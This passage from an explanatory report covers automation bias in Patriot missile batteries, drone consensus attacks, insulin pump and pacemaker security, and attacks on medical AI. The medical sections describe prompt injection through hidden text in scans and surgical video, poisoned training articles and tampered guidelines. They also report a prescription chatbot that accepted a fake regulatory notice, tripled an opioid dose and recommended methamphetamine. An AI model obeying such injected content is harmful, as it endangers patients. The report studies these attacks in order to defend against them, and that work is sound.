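Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before anything could fire. On 2 April, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false track of a ballistic missile appeared on a battery's screen, possibly because of interference between nearby radars. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready, but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired two missiles towards the false track as soon as the launchers were ready. They hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

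The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in this war there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board counted about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If every unit could have seen every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistaken engagements. The real number of encounters was lower, but there were still enough for very rare errors to matter.

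No enemy caused these errors, so they are evidence about supervision, not attacks. But an attacker would want to create the same conditions. Jamming the data link cuts the crew off from other sources. A false track that appears close by leaves little time to think, as do many false tracks sent at once. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check each target, ten decoys take up five minutes, and a real missile among them may arrive before the operator checks it.

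Human judgement can catch a system's error when the person has independent reasons to doubt the system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. He later said that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed any. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no second source to consult.

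A requirement for a human in control needs to specify what that person can see, how long they have to decide, and whether they have practised rejecting the machine's advice. Directive 3000.09 covers part of this by requiring clear displays and training on how a weapon may behave under enemy action. But it would normally exempt an operator-supervised defensive system like Patriot from senior review. The exemption is understandable because operators under missile attack have no time to wait for approval, but officials could carry out the review long before the system goes to war.

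### When one machine misleads the others

Cooperating drones share observations, so one drone's error can spread to the others. Suppose five drones agree on a target's position by repeatedly averaging all five reports. Four have the correct position, but an opponent has taken over the fifth, which always reports a point 100 metres away. After the first exchange, the other four are 20 metres off. The next average includes that error, which puts them 36 metres off, and after ten exchanges they are 89 metres off. Eventually all four agree with the hijacked drone, even though they outnumber it.

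Each drone can prevent this by discarding the highest and lowest reports before averaging, which removes the false one and leaves the honest drones where they were. LeBlanc and colleagues (2013) showed in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that rules of this kind keep the honest members' estimates within the range of their own starting values, provided that the network has enough connections. To withstand one hostile member, each drone must receive reports from at least three others, and the connections must be spread widely enough across the group. An opponent can therefore defeat this defence by hijacking one drone and jamming some of the links between the rest, which is another reason to test cyber-attacks and jamming together.

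The problem is harder if the hijacked drone sends conflicting reports to different members of the group. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that a group can be sure of agreeing despite f such drones only if it has at least 3f + 1 members, so a group needs at least four drones to tolerate one that is hijacked. Digital signatures reduce the number needed, because a drone can then show the others exactly what the hijacked drone sent. However, a signature proves only which drone sent a report, so a captured drone that still holds its key can sign false reports, as can an uncompromised drone whose camera the enemy has fooled.

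Groups of drones can also coordinate by sight if they lose their radio links. Ukrainian observers have reported V2U drones flying in groups with coloured markings on their wings, apparently so that they can recognise one another by camera. Jamming doesn't affect such markings, but an opponent who captures one drone can paint the same colours on another aircraft.

The software that commands the whole group is an even more attractive target. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned of messages urging Delta's users to install malware disguised as updated certificates. CSIS recommends that the US military adopt one common software layer for drones from every manufacturer and service. That would replace today's incompatible systems, but a single intrusion could then reach far more weapons. Each drone should therefore enforce the limits on time, area and number of engagements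 itself, so that an order from the command software can't remove them.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the drones disagree. Suppose four of them identify a vehicle as a rocket launcher, while the fifth, from a better angle, correctly identifies it as a bus. The rule that protected the group from a hijacked member would discard the only correct report. For a strike, it is safer to let any one drone's objection stop the attack until a person has checked the target. A hijacked drone could then shield every target by objecting to every strike, so the group also needs a way to expel a member that keeps doing this.

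## What design principles have been proposed for medical autonomy?

Medical devices often can't be designed to stop when the right action is uncertain, as weapons can, because a patient may depend on them continuously. Designers also have to consider attacks by authorized users, since some of the doctors, billing departments and companies entitled to use the software gain from a wrong answer.

Medical machines differ in how much they decide on their own. An automated insulin pump sets the dose itself, and an implanted defibrillator shocks the heart within seconds of detecting a dangerous rhythm. Surgical robots mostly copy a surgeon's hand movements, so an attacker would target the link between the hands and the instruments. A diagnostic model labels a scan, and a doctor or an insurer's software acts on the label. Clinical agents built on language models read records and recommend treatment.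 *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes one such agent, MIRA, which researchers compared with physicians in interviews with simulated patients.

Hospitals don't always know which agents they are running. In a survey reported in *Bots in charge* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), 72% of health industry leaders said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. The survey came from Imprivata, which sells access-control software and so benefits from concern about unapproved tools.

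### Fraud by people who are allowed in

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to getting paid as a motive for attacks, a more ordinary one than a criminal's wish for a ransom or a hostile government's wish to disrupt hospitals. American insurers use software to approve or reject claims, and doctors and hospitals have long shaped their records to get the decision they want. Some bill for a more expensive service than they provided, while others describe the case truthfully but in terms insurers are more likely to accept. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination, and to list the diseases that make up the syndrome instead.

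Machine learning could extend this practice to images and notes. A classifier labelled a photograph of a harmless mole benign with more than 99% confidence. After Finlayson's team added noise too faint to see, the classifier labelled it malignant with 100% confidence. If an insurer paid for removing a mole only when a classifier flagged it as suspicious, a dishonest clinic could use such noise to get paid. Finlayson's team also imagine a doctor with an unselfish motive, who is sure that a patient needs a strong painkiller and chooses words that lower the patient's risk score, such as "lumbago" instead of "back pain".

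In 2019, a group of researchers knew of no adversarial attack on a medical model outside research. They proposed that devices compute a hash of each image when they capture it and store the hash safely. A hash is a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, so an investigator could detect noise added later. The hash would not reveal that a doctor had tilted the camera to get a different label, because the image was already misleading when the camera recorded it. Requiring a password would not prevent this either, since the doctor would have the password.

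### Pumps, pacemakers and a surgical robot

In June 2019, the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps and change their settings. Too much insulin can cause a coma, and too little can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Medtronic couldn't fix the pumps with an update, so it recalled them and offered replacements. It had identified about 4,000 American patients who might be using the affected pumps. The FDA knew of no confirmed case of harm.

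Some patients valued these pumps for the same weakness, because the open radio link let them connect the pump to a glucose sensor and a small computer that adjusted their insulin automatically. A few had done this before any company sold such a system in the United States. Securing the link would have blocked these patients' software as well as an attacker's.

Fixing a security flaw in an implant carries its own risk. In 2017, the FDA approved new software for Abbott pacemakers that a nearby attacker could have reprogrammed. About 465,000 of these pacemakers were in the United States. Experience with earlier updates suggested that 0.003% of devices would stop working completely, or about 14 of the US pacemakers if every patient had the update. Because of this risk, and because nobody had reported an attack, the FDA and Abbott advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors at the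 next regular visit.

For surgery, most of the evidence comes from Raven II, a research robot that an operator controls over a network. In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci and colleagues interfered with its unencrypted messages while people used it to move rubber blocks. Delaying, dropping or changing messages made the robot hard to control, and the team could also take it over. The robot's safety system stopped it automatically when it received commands to move too fast, so an attacker who kept sending them could make an operation impossible.

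Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) attacked the same robot from inside its control computer. Their malicious software changed commands after the robot's safety check had approved them, which could make an arm jump suddenly. They countered this with a monitor that predicts the physical effect of each command just before it reaches the motors. It detected and stopped harmful commands with an average accuracy of 90%. That is too low for an operating theatre, but checking commands this late is a sound principle because it leaves an attacker fewer places to change them after approval.

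### Hidden text in scans and surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text in a medical image could make a model overlook cancer. The study used 18 images from patients with confirmed tumours, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. The injected text told the model to describe the organ as healthy. In 594 attacks on four models, the share of tumours missed rose from 17–41% without injections to 57–92% with them. Faint or tiny text worked about as well as large text against two of the models.

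Asking a second copy of the model to look for malicious content didn't help three of the four models. For the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a prompt that stressed ethical behaviour cut successful attacks from 65% to 28%. All four models are old, and they missed too many tumours for clinical use even without an attack. Every image contained a tumour, so the study measured missed cancers but not false alarms.

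False text in a video can do more harm when it stays on screen longer. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 clips, with tasks such as finding bleeding or a forgotten sponge. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 80% of questions correctly. False text at the start of a clip lowered this to 71%, and false text throughout lowered it to 50%. GPT-o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24% when the text stayed on screen. Under attack, asking models to reason step by step about bleeding raised one model's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered another's from 50% to 37%.

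### Poisoned medical reading

An attacker can also corrupt a medical model's training data. Alber and colleagues (2025) generated false medical articles and mixed them into the Pile, a large public collection of training text. NYU Langone, where much of the team works, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers, while standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. In one test, that share was a million word fragments out of 100 billion. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost about five dollars to generate. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8%. The increase is modest, but it could affect every hospital that used the model.

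The team also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The 81.3% figure depends on how common harmful passages are. If they made up half of the test, the filter must have flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a hospital where one answer in 100 was harmful, only about 4% of the filter's alarms would be correct, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

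Poisoning requires an attacker to act long before a model is used in patient care. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often the more pressing risk for tools that look up documents or take actions, because a single altered note or web page can be enough for an attack.

### Clinical agents that trust a false note

A clinical agent often has to decide which document to rely on. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on the same 500 invented cases. In each case, the model chose between a real treatment guideline and a copy with one harmful or misleading change. The models chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time. They chose it most often when it left out a drug warning (61.7%) and least often when it was labeled as out of date (11.9%).

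The order of the documents mattered more than their content. The models chose the real guideline 82.3% of the time when it came first, but only 36.7% when it came second. A simple model shows how little they relied on content. Suppose a model recognises the real guideline in a share d of cases, and otherwise guesses, picking the first document with probability q. Then

d + (1 − d)q = 0.823 and d + (1 − d)(1 − q) = 0.367.

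Adding the equations gives 1 + d = 1.19, so the models behaved as if they recognised the real guideline in 19% of cases and picked the first document in 78% of the rest. An attacker who can push a false document to the top of the search results would therefore have a large advantage.

The test was artificial because the models had no tools and had to choose one of two documents. A doctor might also fail to notice that a warning was missing without the original to compare. This supports checking a guideline's source, for example by its publisher's digital signature, instead of asking a model to judge whether the guideline looks right.

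*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) is the strongest recent test of defences. It studies systems in which several medical agents discuss a case before deciding. In one example, the agents correctly recommended the drug zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV. After the researchers added a note claiming expert consensus, the agents recommended reassurance instead.

Discussion among agents did not consistently protect against attacks, because every agent read the same false note. With the Llama model, attacks changed 61% of correct answers to the attacker's choice when agents worked together in the MDAgents system, compared with 52% when a single model worked alone. With Qwen, attacks changed 27% in MDAgents and 29% with a single model.

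The researchers' defence copies the medical record-keeping practice of separating what staff observed from what they concluded. One model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses. If any of the judgements supports the system's decision, another model checks each judgement against the findings alone. The defence deletes unsupported judgements and asks the agents to decide again. The table shows the results for MDAgents on 591 exam questions under eight kinds of attack.

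| Defence | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: accuracy without an attack | Llama: attack success | Llama: accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 26.8% | 89.3% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| **Warning in the prompt** | 18.7% | 90.5% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| **PromptArmor, which removes injections** | 15.0% | 90.7% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| **Checking judgements against findings** | 3.7% | 89.0% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

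The defence did less well when the systems wrote free-text recommendations, cutting the share of harmful answers from 27–33% to 12–20%. It also relies on the findings being true. Someone who inserted a false potassium result, for example, would probably give the checking model false evidence.

Some studies give the attacker so much access that their success rates are a poor measure of how well the model resists attack. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, got three leading models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 simulated conversations. The study assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser altered messages before they reached the model. Code with that access might also be able to change the answer on the screen, even if the model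 resisted the attack.

### The prescription bot in Utah

In early 2026, Utah let Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions. That January, the security firm Mindgard gave the company's chatbot an invented regulatory notice. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) reports that the chatbot accepted the notice and tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) adds that Mindgard also got it to recommend methamphetamine as a treatment.

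The company and the state replied that Mindgard had tested Doctronic's public chatbot, not the renewal system. SC Media reports that the pilot excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin and has further safeguards. Mindgard therefore didn't show that anyone could obtain a dangerous prescription. But it found that the chatbot could write the false dose into a clinical note, which might then go to a doctor for approval.

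Simple software could stop such a dose without detecting the deception. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends fixed checks that verify important facts before an agent acts. It also recommends that the system fail clearly and call a person when information is missing or contradictory. In a renewal system, ordinary code could compare the new dose with the last one a doctor prescribed, as recorded in the pharmacy's database rather than the conversation. The code would refuse any increase, regardless of any notice the chatbot had read.

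### Known harm to patients

None of these experiments injured anyone, because the Raven II operators moved blocks and the studies of medical models used stored images or simulated cases. The lack of reported harm from pumps and pacemakers is reassuring, but some harm may have gone unrecognized. A doctor could easily mistake an overdose caused by a false radio command for an ordinary dosing error, and a device that doesn't record who sent each command leaves little evidence of the real cause.

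Attacks have contributed to harm by making hospital services unavailable. In June 2024, criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

### Do clinicians notice manipulated advice?

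Many safety plans rely on a doctor to catch a machine's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggested rating was right, the radiologists chose the correct one about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

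Doctors also struggle when someone alters the image itself. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues used a neural network to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists almost always accepted the altered scans as real. Even after learning that some scans were false, they misjudged most of the altered ones. With a hospital's permission, the team also showed that a small device on the hospital's network could intercept scans on their way from the scanner. If the scanner digitally signed each image, software could detect such a change immediately.

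Conversation may be even more persuasive. *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a chatbot can steer experienced doctors into dangerous mistakes without making them suspicious.

Doctors can check a machine's decisions better when they have independent information, as Stanislav Petrov did when he rejected a missile warning. They are likely to approve a prescription without scrutiny if the screen shows only "renew at 60 mg". Also showing the previous dose and the source of the new one gives them a reason to object. Asking doctors to record their own opinion before they see the machine's would be a stronger check, but it would take up much of the time the machine is supposed to save.

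### Keeping attackers out and letting emergency staff in

If a patient with an implanted defibrillator collapses far from home, the local hospital may need to read or reprogram the device at once, but its staff will not have the password. Suppose doctors need urgent access to 10,000 implants a year, and lacking the password proves fatal in one case in 1,000. Ten patients a year would die because of the password requirement, although no attack on an implant is known to have killed anyone. The FDA recognised this problem in 2014, when it told manufacturers that security should not unreasonably hinder access to devices intended for emergencies.

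Giving every hospital the same master key would allow access in an emergency, but a leak from any one of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States would expose every patient. Patients could carry their own keys on a bracelet or card, but they might not have them when they collapse.

Several proposals grant access to an implant only from close to the patient. Rasmussen and colleagues (2009) designed an implant that measures how long sound takes to travel between it and the device requesting access. In air, sound takes about 0.3 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres and 29 milliseconds to travel 10 metres, and a distant attacker can't make it travel faster. *Heart-to-Heart* (2013) requires the programmer to touch the patient and measure the heartbeat at the same time as the implant, which grants access if the two measurements match. Both designs would let a paramedic gain access within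 seconds while blocking someone using a radio across the street.

Gollakota and colleagues (2011) proposed a different solution for implants that patients already have. The patient wears a small radio shield that jams unauthorised commands, and emergency staff can remove it. An attacker could remove it too, but would have to approach the patient, who might notice.

Designers can also limit what emergency access allows. Holding a magnet over most implanted defibrillators stops them from delivering shocks, and normal operation usually resumes when the magnet is removed. A magnet makes most pacemakers pace the heart at a fixed rate. Anyone can use a magnet without a password, but only at the patient's chest, and the effect is limited and temporary. Permanent changes to the device's settings can then require a key. For a wearable insulin pump, staff don't need electronic access to stop an overdose,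 because they can disconnect the tube and treat the patient by hand.

Hospital software often uses a "break-glass" rule, which lets a doctor without permission open a record in an emergency. The system logs the access and alerts someone who reviews the reason. This works for reading records, where the fear of punishment deters most abuse, but it is a poor safeguard for giving drugs because a later review can't undo an injection.

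### American rules as design principles

Since 29 March 2023, Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new submissions for medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA counts devices with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect. Its nonbinding guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, revised in February 2026, recommends what manufacturers should submit. The table applies the law and the guidance to a pump like those in the 2019 recall.

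| Principle | Where it comes from | What it would mean for an insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| **Assume a hostile network** | Guidance on threat modelling | The pump rejects any command unless it can verify the sender and confirm that the message is new |
| **Know every component** | Section 524B, which requires a software bill of materials, a list of the software parts inside | When someone finds a flaw in a radio library, the manufacturer can quickly identify the affected pumps |
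| **Be able to repair it** | Section 524B, which requires a plan for handling flaws, regular updates and faster ones for critical flaws | Patients get a signed update instead of a replacement pump |
| **Test it as an attacker would** | Guidance on security testing | Testers try to forge, alter and replay commands, and report how independent they were and how long they had |
| **Keep one attack from reaching many patients** | Guidance on security architecture | Each pump has its own key, so breaking into one doesn't open the others |

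The guidance advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary on the hospital network can alter, drop and replay messages. A telesurgery robot that followed this guidance would have resisted much of what Bonaci's team did to Raven II, but no measure in the guidance can restore messages that an attacker blocks.

Section 524B leaves two gaps. Devices that the FDA authorised earlier can stay in use for many years without meeting it. And since 2016, American law has not counted certain programs that give recommendations to clinicians as medical devices, provided that, among other conditions, they don't analyse medical images and they let the clinician independently review the reasons for each recommendation. This exclusion relies on clinicians to catch errors, but the mammography experiment suggests that they often miss them.

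### Models that change after approval

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, model theft and inputs designed to evade a model among the threats that manufacturers should address, in addition to ordinary software flaws.

The FDA also lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and how the company will make and test them. For example, a company with an approved plan to retrain a skin-cancer classifier for new cameras could do so without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

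If such a plan covers that kind of retraining, it could help a manufacturer respond quickly to a new attack, but the new data could also introduce a backdoor. In the driving experiment described earlier, altering 2.31% of the training images was enough to plant one. If one dishonest clinic supplies 300 of the 10,000 new images a classifier learns from, it controls 3% of them. The plan should therefore limit each source's share, record where every image came from and let the manufacturer return to the previous version.

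### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses manipulation of models more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Systems that keep learning must also prevent biased outputs from distorting their later training.

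Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and European device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act's duties for these high-risk products were originally set to begin on 2 August 2027. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 August 2028. Existing device law already requires protection against unauthorised access, but it doesn't mention adversarial examples.

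The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in the main clause of Article 15 describes a hacker better than a doctor who words a note to get a claim approved. The doctor is an authorised user, so the clause may not cover the fraud that Finlayson and colleagues described, although the article's duty to address adversarial examples arguably does.

### Are the rules too general?

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and problems in applying it to real models. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but doesn't specify how much a test should assume an attacker knows or how many attempts it should allow. The paper aims to inform the technical standards and benchmarks that will fill in the details.

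Experiments with clinical agents show why those details matter. In tests on MDAgents, two injections gave the model an explicit instruction, and the best existing defence against each one stopped it. A manufacturer that tested only those two could truthfully report complete success. But the note claiming expert consensus worked in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even against the defence that did best on it. The choice of measurement also matters, because an attack that changes an answer's format can count as a success without endangering anyone. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of 9,697 medical cases, therefore scores the severity of clinical harm separately.

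Regulators have good reasons to avoid fixed tests. The same rules have to cover thermometers, pacemakers and language models, and attackers change their methods faster than governments change regulations. Finlayson and colleagues warned in 2019 that acting too early could commit medicine to the wrong threat model. A rule written that year would probably have required tests with faint image noise, and a clinical agent could pass such a test and still treat a false note as true. They also argued that keeping vulnerable algorithms out of hospitals until they are secure might harm more patients than it protects.

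Utah's agreement with Doctronic is an example of flexible wording. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) requires the company to update its cybersecurity framework regularly to address emerging threats, and waives no cybersecurity law. The update requirement could cover false regulatory notices, but it largely lets the company decide what counts as a threat. The Next Web argues that the FDA, not a state commerce department, should set the rules for such systems. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked Utah's medical licensing board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

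Regulators can require manufacturers to disclose how thoroughly they attacked their own product without prescribing a test method. The FDA already asks for the scope, duration and methods of penetration tests, and how independent the testers were. Regulators could ask for the same details about attacks on the learned model, along with whether the testers knew the defence and how many attempts they made.
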